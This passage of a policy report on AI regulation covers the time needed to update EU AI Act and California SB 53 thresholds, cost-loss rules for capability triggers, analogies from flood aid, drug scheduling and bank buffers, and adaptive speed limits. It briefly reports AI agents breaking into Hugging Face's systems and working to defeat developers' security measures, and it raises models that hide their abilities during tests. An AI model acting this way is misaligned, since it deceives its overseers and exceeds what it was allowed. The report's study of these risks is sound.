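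A model can also improve after testing ends. EU legislators accept in Recital 111 of the AI Act that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since their trial make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the weaknesses that had limited the novices. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes using changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which could give a regulator a reason to test it again.

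The safety margin in the example allows 10 percentage points for better elicitation, which may be far too little. In the earlier calculation, a tool for retrying failed steps raised a model's success rate on 20-step attacks from 12%, below the 15% pass mark, to 82%. The company should therefore include such tools in the June test and repeat the test when much better ones appear.

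## How long it takes to change the legal boundary

A forecast or test result helps a regulator only if the new duties take effect before the capability can cause harm. Officials first have to notice and confirm the signal, decide to respond and change the rule. Companies then have to comply. A warning is early enough if the lead time L is longer than all of this together:

L > t(detect) + t(decide) + t(enact) + t(comply)

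In the running example, the January plan comes eight months before the September release. If the company needs six months to protect its model against theft and restrict its cyber abilities, the regulator has two months for everything else. The stages can overlap, since a company that expects a new duty may start preparing early. However, it has little reason to spend much on complying with a rule that officials might still drop.

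### The steps of a delegated act

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold or add a high-risk use by delegated act, without going through the full legislative process. Article 97 of the AI Act and the EU's general rules on delegated acts set the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. Its departments agree on a draft, which the Commission normally publishes for four weeks of public comment.
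3. The Commission adopts the act and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act, but neither can amend it. If both say early that they will not object, the wait ends.
5. The Commission publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal. It enters into force 20 days later unless it names another date.

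The law sets no time limit for the first three steps. The table gives an illustrative schedule in which nothing goes badly wrong.

| Stage | Limit set by law | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal and decide to act | None | 2 months |
| Consult, draft and adopt | None | 5 months |
| Wait for objections | 3 months, or 6 if extended | 3 months |
| Publish and enter into force | Usually 20 days after publication | 1 month |
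| Comply | Whatever the act allows | 6 months |
| Total | – | 17 months |

Suppose a measured ability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. In the 17 months between the signal and the date companies must comply, it would grow by a factor of 2^(17/4), or about 19. Models that could complete two-hour tasks when the signal appeared would be completing tasks of about 38 hours by the compliance date.

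By the same calculation, a regulator that wants the duties in place before models reach a time horizon of 40 hours has to start changing the legal boundary when models reach about 2.1 hours. If it had waited until early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, models on this trend would have passed 40 hours about seven months later, ten months before the duties took effect.

A forecast 17 months ahead is also less certain. Growth over that period ranges from about 10-fold to 31-fold across METR's confidence interval for the doubling time. An officer who plans for the middle of that range could be several months early or late even if the trend holds.

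The same problem affects a compute threshold. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 4.7 in 17 months. If the Commission wanted to cover models as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP at the time of the signal, it would have to set the new threshold at about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, because a threshold of 10^25 would already be out of date when compliance began.

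Under a 2016 agreement between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, EU legislators can include an urgency procedure for delegated acts in a law, mainly for matters such as health, safety and security. An urgent act takes effect without delay and stays in force unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97 contains no such procedure, so even a delegated act that everyone supports has to wait until Parliament and the Council have both said they will not object or the three months have run out.

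### What the Commission may change

For the class of the most capable models, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Relevant developments include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission could therefore add a benchmark index to the compute threshold by delegated act. But "when necessary" leaves the timing to the Commission, and the article specifies no measurement that would oblige it to start.

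The Commission's power over high-risk uses is narrower, because Article 7 limits additions and changes to the eight areas in Annex III. The Commission could add a new kind of hiring software, because employment is one of the areas, but not software that plans experiments with dangerous viruses for private laboratories, unless that use fit one of the areas. Adding an area requires an amending law, which the Commission proposes and Parliament and the Council must both pass.

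The Commission can also remove a use if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission follows the same procedure to remove a use as to add one, including the three months for objections. A mistaken addition would therefore burden companies for most of a year after the Commission recognised the mistake.

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of high-risk uses needs amending. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the list's areas or add new ones. It can act between reviews, but if officials wait for the next yearly review, they could take almost 12 months to consider a signal that arrives just after the last one. An ability that doubles every four months grows almost eightfold in that time. If signals arrive at random, the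 average delay is six months, enough for such an ability to grow almost threefold.

### The unfinished update of the 10^25 threshold

LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and governments were asking to replace it before the Commission had any power to enforce it.

The first push was to loosen the rule. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 at the European AI Board, where their representatives coordinate on the Act. It wanted to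 keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules.

The review was still on the agenda in early 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, probably those in Annex XIII that the Commission uses to designate individual models. It was unclear whether the Commission had postponed the lower-priority items beyond 2026.

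In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and analysts expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August, but as of December 2026 Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, 16 months after the reports of a planned briefing. In that time, an ability that doubles every four months grows 16-fold.

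So far, the delay has come before the formal procedure, while the Commission decides what to do. One likely reason is that growing training budgets favor raising the threshold, while efficiency gains favor lowering it. Even with better forecasts of both trends, the Commission would still have to decide whether to care more about the burden on companies or the models it might miss.

A trigger agreed in advance could at least force a decision. For example, the Commission could promise to propose a new threshold, or publish its reasons for keeping the old one, within 60 days after any model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matches the reference model on a benchmark index. Companies and governments would still disagree about whether and how to change the threshold, but the review would start without anyone having to argue for it.

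### How the EU postponed the high-risk duties

Companies also need to know how to comply, and the EU's record on this is poor. A company that follows an official technical standard for high-risk systems is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

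The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. One stated reason for the delays was the missing standards.

A use that the Commission adds to Annex III this winter will therefore face no high-risk duties for about a year, however quickly the delegated act goes through. This delay matters more because employers and banks can adopt more capable systems in the meantime. The Commission has no legal power to bring the duties forward for one urgent use.

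A company that enters the class of the most capable models should need less time to comply than the maker of a hiring system in 2026, because it can already follow the Code of Practice. The Code sets out the evaluations, safeguards and reports that the AI Office expects, although it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

The EU can also change the Act quickly when it has to. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later, after both Parliament and the Council had agreed to it. That is half the time the Commission has already spent considering the compute threshold, which it could change with a much simpler procedure. The EU had to pass the Omnibus by August, when companies would otherwise have faced the duties with no standards to follow, but it has no deadline for changing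 the threshold.

### California's review of its definitions

California gave its officials less power to change the legal boundary than the Commission has. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to the California Legislature's summary. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

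What remains is a yearly recommendation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first should cover models at the frontier of AI development, the second the developers at the frontier who make them, and the third the well-resourced ones. The California Department of Technology lists what it has to take into account:

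- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition as far as this fits the purposes of SB 53
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether people other than the developer can verify it

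Compute meets the third criterion better than evaluations do, because evaluations need a model to test. The fifth criterion is harder for compute to meet, because developers usually keep their compute totals secret. Outsiders could verify a capability test more easily if they had access to the model, but they would learn the result later. The department will have to trade one criterion against the other, and the law does not rank them.

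The first criterion could matter most in practice. If Congress adopted Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it conflicted with the purposes of SB 53. California's threshold would then fall tenfold because of a federal decision, regardless of the department's own evidence.

Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warned that better algorithms could produce riskier models below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It pointed out that the law would not cover the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models now gives the department direct evidence that some frontier models fall below the threshold. This is a strong reason to change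 the definition if it is supposed to cover models at the frontier.

That evidence may be too late for the first review. The department said it would consider only public input that arrived through its form before 1 June 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Anthropic made its disclosure on 4 December. The law requires the department to assess "recent evidence and developments", so it can still consider both events on its own initiative. If it does not, the next opportunity will be the report due in January 2028.

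As of August 2026, the department had not filed its first report on the 10^26 threshold, which was due on 1 January 2027, according to the register of agency reports in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Whatever the department recommends, the definitions will not change until the Legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it.

### California's response to the Hugging Face incident

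The incident did lead to a separate, faster review of California's rules. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises these as incidents that involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state said the break-in did not meet this threshold.

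Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave a different explanation, blaming reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If the state is right, the problem was the definition of an incident, and a lower compute threshold would not have made this one reportable. The department's yearly review would not fix that definition either, because it covers only the definitions of models and developers.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites both AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security measures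 and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations that California's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and make companies report more kinds of incidents. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

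The summary contains no new figure for the compute threshold. But if baseline standards applied to every AI company, the threshold would matter less, because developers below it would still have some duties. Those standards would have to be light for companies whose models pose little danger.

Both the recommendations and the department's report require action by the Legislature. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028. That would be about 17 months after the break-in, which is how long the whole process takes in the worked example, and some companies would still need time to comply. Legislators can make a bill take effect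 as soon as the governor signs it, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Developers disclose how they manage risks, and government bodies check what they say. The report also recommends ensuring that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. This could shorten the time it takes to detect a danger and decide how to respond. But California went from the incident to detailed recommendations in about four months, while enactment may take more than a year. More evidence will not speed up enactment much unless it persuades two thirds of legislators that the matter is urgent.

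### Faster routes for single models and emergencies

A regulator can save most of this time by applying the stricter rules to a single model without changing the boundary. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold without waiting for Parliament or the Council, though it must still hear the provider and give reasons. Suppose the distilled model described earlier, with a training total of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, proves good at attacking software. If the Commission takes one month to confirm this and two to designate the model, and the safeguards then take six months to build, the process takes nine months. A similar model from another company would need its own designation, so this route works best while dangerous models below the threshold are rare.

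The United States can move a whole class of drugs quickly through emergency scheduling. US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, with the strictest rules in Schedule I. Permanently adding a drug normally requires a scientific and medical evaluation and a review of eight factors. To avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, the Attorney General can add a drug temporarily after considering only three of those factors, which concern patterns of abuse and the risk to public health. The order can take effect 30 days after public notice. It lasts two years and can be extended for a third while the permanent procedure is under way.

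The Drug Enforcement Administration used this power against variants of the opioid fentanyl. Chemists had been altering the molecule slightly to produce drugs not yet on the list. On 29 December 2017, the agency gave notice that it would issue an order covering all variants with certain chemical structures, and the order took effect 39 days later, on 6 February 2018. It included substances that nobody had yet tested or made. The agency was in effect predicting from their structure that they would be dangerous, much as regulators who use a compute threshold predict from the compute used in training that a model will be capable.

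The temporary order came quickly, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent only in July 2025, more than seven years later. An expiry date is supposed to make officials either produce better evidence or drop the restriction. Legislators can defeat that purpose by renewing the order each time it runs out, so a restriction based on a false alarm could last for years.

A similar power for AI could let a regulator restrict access to a model's dangerous abilities for a few months while the regulator ran more tests. Companies could obey such an order faster than they could build new safeguards, because switching off a feature takes less time than securing a model against theft. The emergency shutdown power proposed in California would be one version of this power. Such orders would do little about a model the developer had already released openly.

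Legislators can also do the slow work of writing the trigger and the duties into law before any warning arrives, so that a model enters the stricter class as soon as it meets the condition. The compute thresholds already work this way, and a capability trigger could too, with one month to confirm the result and six months to comply. The table compares the routes for an ability that doubles every four months.

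| Route | Assumed time from signal to protection | Growth in the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, objection period extended | 20 months | 32-fold |
| Delegated act, objection period not extended | 17 months | 19-fold |
| Delegated act, both institutions agree at once | 14 months | 11-fold |
| Designation of one model | 9 months | 4.8-fold |
| Capability trigger already in law | 7 months | 3.4-fold |
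| Temporary order restricting access | 3 months | 1.7-fold |

Only the last two routes fit within the eight-month lead time in the running example, and the capability trigger fits only if a January forecast can set it off. If it depends on the June test results, the model will be released in September, about four months before the safeguards are ready, unless the law also makes the company delay the release. An automatic trigger can also be wrong. The provider then needs a quick way to challenge the result, because correcting the trigger itself would take another delegated act or another statute.

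## How certain a regulator should be before acting

An automatic trigger saves time, but it will sometimes fire for a harmless model. How much evidence a regulator should require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for such choices, called the cost-loss rule.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If p is the probability that the harm will occur without the precaution, acting is worthwhile when:

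p > C / L

*Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) gives the example of spending $200 to avoid a $1,000 loss from a natural hazard. Acting pays if the chance of the hazard is above 20%.

In the running example, p is the probability that the company's new model is dangerous. The earlier calculation assumed that 50 groups a year would attempt attacks with such a model and complete 40% of them. If a completed attack does $20 million of damage on average, a dangerous model causes a loss of $400 million in its first year. If protecting the model and restricting its cyber abilities would cost the company and its customers $80 million, the regulator should act when p is above 80/400, or 20%.

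Early rules rarely prevent the whole loss. If they prevent a fraction e of it, the threshold for acting becomes C / (eL). For example, rules that prevent half the loss raise a 20% threshold to 40%.

The threshold falls if the regulator can lift the duties once a model proves harmless. Let K be the cost of duties that the regulator lifts early. Acting is worthwhile when the expected net benefit for a dangerous model, p(eL − C), exceeds the expected waste on a harmless one, (1 − p)K. Rearranged, this is:

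p > K / (K + eL − C)

If lifting the duties after the June test limits the waste to $20 million, the threshold is 20 / (20 + 200 − 80), or about 14%. The regulator can then act on much weaker evidence, even though the safeguards still stop only half of the damage.

The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such estimates would make the assumptions public, but for extreme losses they may not settle whether to act. If an $80 million precaution could prevent a $1 trillion disaster, the threshold for acting is a 0.008% probability. The forecasts of outbreak risk that Parry and colleagues collected fell on both sides of that figure, so those forecasters would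 disagree about whether to take the precaution.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

When dangerous models are rare, even a good trigger's alarms are usually false. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a trigger fires for 80% of the dangerous ones (its hit rate) and 10% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 models, it fires for 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are for dangerous models.

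An alarm therefore raises the probability of danger from 5% to 30%. This justifies duties with a threshold of 14% or 20%, but not 40%. The table applies the earlier costs to all 1,000 models.

| Policy | Cost of duties | Remaining damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Always act, all damage prevented | $80 billion | $0 | $80 billion |
| Act on alarms, all damage prevented | $10.8 billion | $4 billion | $14.8 billion |
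| Act on alarms, half prevented | $10.8 billion | $12 billion | $22.8 billion |
| Act on alarms, half prevented, duties lifted early for harmless models | $5.1 billion | $12 billion | $17.1 billion |

If the duties are half effective and the regulator cannot lift them, the trigger is worse than doing nothing. The same trigger is worthwhile if harmless models can leave the stricter class quickly.

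The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of alarms that are wrong. In this example the rate is 10% and the ratio is 70%, so a developer could truthfully advertise the 10% figure even though most of the trigger's alarms are wrong.

### Aid released on flood and drought forecasts

Humanitarian organisations also have to decide how certain to be before they release money ahead of a disaster. In 2025 they released money early 146 times in 54 countries, spending almost $120 million and reaching 9.6 million people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026).

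*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) describes one such trigger. Agencies start to prepare when a global model's ten-day forecast gives a more than 50% chance that the Jamuna river will exceed a flow it reaches about once in five years. They release the aid when a national five-day forecast puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Household surveys had shown that people must leave their homes at about one metre above that level, and the designers subtracted 15 centimetres to allow for forecast error. The pass mark for the simulated attacks includes the same kind of safety margin.

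The United Nations had approved the money and the plans in advance. When the flood forecast crossed the threshold on 4 July 2020, its emergency fund released the money within four hours. More than 220,000 people received help before the flooding became life-threatening.

The preparation trigger was much less accurate than this success suggests. In records going back to 1987, it would have fired five times, but the river reached the release level after only two. It would also have missed three of the five times the river reached that level. A false alarm does little harm because agencies only prepare at this stage. After a miss, the later forecast can still release the aid.

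Aid organisations can also fail to act before a disaster. PreventionWeb's *Flash floods in Bangladesh* recounts that no one activated an early-action plan when severe flash floods hit the north-east of the country in June 2022. Bangladesh had extensive experience with such plans, but a trigger built for one river cannot warn of floods on another. Similarly, a regulator cannot use a test of an AI model's cyber abilities to judge its biological ones.

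Drought forecasts look months ahead, which is closer to the lead time that AI regulators need. *Forecasting, thresholds, and triggers* (Pasqui and Quaresima, 2023) reports an average hit rate of 74% for drought triggers in Mozambique and a false-alarm ratio of 59%, so about 41% of alarms were right. Early action is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 41% of the loss it prevents.

Mozambique now uses a system in which two forecasts, one made earlier and one closer to the season, must agree before drought aid is released. In *Ready, Set & Go! An anticipatory action system against droughts*, Guimarães Nobre, Towner and colleagues (2024) compared this system with three simpler triggers and found that it had higher hit rates, fewer false alarms and longer lead times.

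Two randomised trials suggest that early aid helps when the forecast is right. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) studied 438 villages in Bangladesh and Nepal. Some received cash within days of a flood's peak, and others received the same amount a month or more later. A few weeks after the flood, the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption and reported less depression. The two groups later did equally well. *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (International Rescue Committee, 2023) found that households in north-eastern Nigeria that received cash before the flood peak took more steps to adapt and invested more in productive assets than those that received it afterwards.

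Christian and colleagues did not test how much harm false alarms do, because the floods came and both groups had been chosen beforehand. False alarms also do less harm when they trigger cash payments than when they trigger AI rules. A family can still spend money it received for a flood that never came, but a company delayed for months by unnecessary rules cannot recover the lost time.

### Bank capital buffers

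Bank regulators have a forecast-based trigger that imposes a burden. Under the 2010 Basel III agreement, they can make banks build up a buffer of extra capital during a credit boom to draw on in a downturn. The guide for this buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far a country's ratio of private credit to GDP is above its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of two percentage points, then rises steadily to 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets at a gap of ten points.

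Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend, was among the best single warning signs of a banking crisis in the following few years. They looked for thresholds that caught at least two thirds of past crises while keeping false alarms low. Such a threshold could miss up to a third of crises even in the data used to choose it.

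The agreement allows national authorities to override the guide, and they often have, in both directions. In 2016 the gaps in China and Canada were above ten points, but neither country imposed the buffer, and neither had a systemic banking crisis within three years. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 1% in 2018 although Britain's gap was well below zero. Several European authorities now keep a buffer in normal times regardless of the gap.

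These overrides may have been sensible, since officials knew things that the indicator left out. But when officials can override the indicator, banks cannot use it to predict the rule, and a government under pressure can ignore a warning. The agreement handles timing well. Banks normally get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once, so officials can undo a mistaken increase faster than they can impose one.

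### Why AI is a harder case

Economists could calibrate the credit gap on dozens of banking crises, but AI regulators have no comparable set of disasters. A method that works on past data may also fail in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

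It can also take a long time to show that a sound trigger is worth using. MacLeod and colleagues simulated a million sequences of events and forecasts for a hazard that strikes once in five years. With a hit rate above 80% and a false-alarm ratio below 50%, users needed at least ten forecasts to be 95% sure of saving money compared with never acting. With a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm ratio of 60%, they needed at least 50. A run of early false alarms could lead a government to cancel a useful trigger before its benefits became clear.

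An AI regulator could collect forecasts faster than an aid agency that watches one rainy season a year. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 48 models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2028. With the error rates above, the trigger would fire for six or seven of them, and about two of those alarms would be correct. The simulation assumes that the hazard stays equally frequent, but AI capabilities are growing. If the share of dangerous models rose from 5% to 20% and the trigger's error rates stayed the same, 67% of alarms would be correct instead of 30%. A regulator that abandoned the trigger after early false alarms would then lose it as it became more reliable.

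Developers also react to the rule, and can change how they train or test a model to avoid a threshold. Rivers don't react to being measured. Banks are an intermediate case, because tighter rules can push lending towards less regulated firms.

### What an alarm should do

The most direct design is to impose the full duties automatically. This avoids the legislative delays described earlier and leaves officials little room to give in to pressure. Abaluck's proposal for AI forecasters would pause development automatically. In the example with 1,000 models, however, imposing the full duties automatically would burden 95 harmless models to catch 40 dangerous ones.

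Under a presumption open to rebuttal, an alarm places a model in the stricter class unless the developer shows that it is harmless. The EU's compute presumption works this way. Suppose an alarm flags 95 harmless models and 40 dangerous ones, and developers rebut the presumption for 80% of the harmless models and, by mistake, for 10% of the dangerous ones. The stricter class then contains 19 harmless and 36 dangerous models, so about 65% of the classifications are right. This approach depends on the evidence developers can offer, and a dangerous model can look harmless if testing fails to draw out its full capabilities.

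If a forecast only triggers a review, it burdens developers of harmless models the least, but it protects nobody during the review. Officials may also take too long to finish, as the European Commission has with its review of the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold. A deadline would help, especially if temporary duties took effect automatically when officials missed it.

The duties can also increase in steps, each with its own threshold. In the table's example, each row gives only the cost and benefit that its step adds to the previous one.

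| Step | Added cost | Added damage prevented if the model is dangerous | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator and run more tests | $1 million | $40 million | 2.5% |
| Restrict cyber abilities to vetted users | $20 million | $80 million | 25% |
| Delay release until all safeguards are ready | $150 million | $250 million | 60% |

Notification and testing are worthwhile for every model, since 5% are dangerous. After an alarm, the probability that a model is dangerous is 30%, which justifies restricting access but not delaying the release. Suppose the company runs another test, which detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the model fails, the probability rises to 79% and a delay is justified. If it passes, the probability falls to about 4.5% and the regulator can lift the restrictions. These figures assume that errors in the alarm and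 the test are independent. If both rely on the same flawed benchmark, the test adds much less information.

An expiry date also limits the damage from a false alarm. To avoid repeated extensions like those of the US order on fentanyl variants, the law could require new evidence for each renewal.

For most models, duties that rise in steps and expire are the best of these designs, because they match the burden to the evidence and reduce the harm done if the regulator is wrong. They work less well for openly released models, because a regulator cannot move to a stricter step after release.

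### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how fast a regulator should let a company scale up a technology, rather than treating regulation as a single decision about whether to act. In the paper's mathematical model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. People learn about it by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, so it may lock in a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

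The company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about harm or gains too much from success. Suppose the next increase in scale gives society a 70% chance of gaining 100 and a 30% chance of losing 300. Society's expected loss is 20. If the company receives the whole gain but bears only 40% of any loss, its expected gain is 34, so it goes ahead.

The proposed remedy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose, given what it knows, if it controlled the technology itself. No company may exceed the cap, and a company below it pays nothing. As evidence arrives, the regulator can raise the cap faster if the technology looks safe or hold it where it is if the evidence is bad.

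Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately learns and however much its interests differ from society's within the model. Intuitively, a company this eager to take risks slows down voluntarily only when it has good reason to. In the example, the company bears only part of any loss, so an increase that looks bad to the company looks even worse to society. The regulator therefore only has to prevent the company from going too fast.

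They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy that has that guarantee and that a regulator would never later want to replace. A government can therefore follow it without binding its successors. Waiting is even more valuable if people can use the time to develop safeguards.

For AI, the cap might limit how much the largest training run can grow each year. A forecast would then need to cover only the next increase in scale, which suits methods that work best close to existing data. But the model has only one company and a scale that the regulator can observe. With several competing developers and rapidly improving algorithms, a cap on compute would not limit capabilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

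They also write that, in hindsight, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling. That version of the paper dates from June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, which weakens the argument about harm but doesn't affect the one about learning from scaling.

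### Acting early, sparing harmless models and building resilience

The strongest reason to act early is that some mistakes cannot be undone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that testing before release comes too late for some dangers. Thieves could steal a model from its developer, a capable model might recognise a test and hide its abilities, and users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, for as little as $200. The paper recommends that governments define which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development begins.

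*The Closing Window* (2026) examines whether governments will still be able to restrict AI development if they later decide they must. It considers a plan that would limit training compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production. A government could build some of that monitoring before deciding whether to limit any model. Monitoring alone is less burdensome than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it.

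False alarms make developers of harmless models lose time and money, and their customers go without useful products. Some delays also reduce safety, because a model that can find flaws in software can help defenders repair them. A regulator that leaves these losses out of C, the harm from a false alarm, will set its threshold too low.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can provide valuable time but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which they call resilience the most neglected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sets out ways to improve resilience without extraordinary restrictions and discusses why governments have been reluctant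 to invest in it.

Resilience reduces the loss whichever model causes it. If power companies repaired flaws faster and restored service sooner, the average damage from a completed attack might fall from $20 million to $10 million. That would reduce the loss from a dangerous model from $400 million to $200 million and raise the threshold for the original $80 million precaution from 20% to 40%, so an alarm that was right 30% of the time would no longer justify the precaution. It would also halve the damage from the ten dangerous models that the trigger missed, which stricter duties for the other models could not do.

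This is a good reason to invest in resilience regardless of the forecasts, but resilience does not replace triggers. Repairing old infrastructure takes years, and some biological threats could still cause enormous losses despite the investment. An early alarm can also guide resilience work, for example by identifying which flaws power companies need to repair before a model's release.

### Who should set the threshold

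Forecasters can estimate the probability of harm, but how to weigh lives, money and delayed benefits is a political choice. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked experts in autumn 2024 who should make that choice. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 took part. The table shows average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

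| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They strongly favoured closer scrutiny of a model that exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but were neutral on applying a strict rule such as a ban on release (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. These answers support using uncertain forecasts to start reviews and light duties. The experts were also fairly neutral about checking models against thresholds before training (0.46), when a forecast would give the most lead time.

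The survey measures opinion, and its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. It also predates the incidents of 2026. A broad panel could be slow, so it might be better for the panel to set the thresholds in advance and for a regulator to decide individual cases.

### Staying just under the line

Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. A company could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the EU's presumption, or test its model with poor prompts to keep its score at 14% when the threshold is 15%. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that companies may play down risks (1.44) and that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

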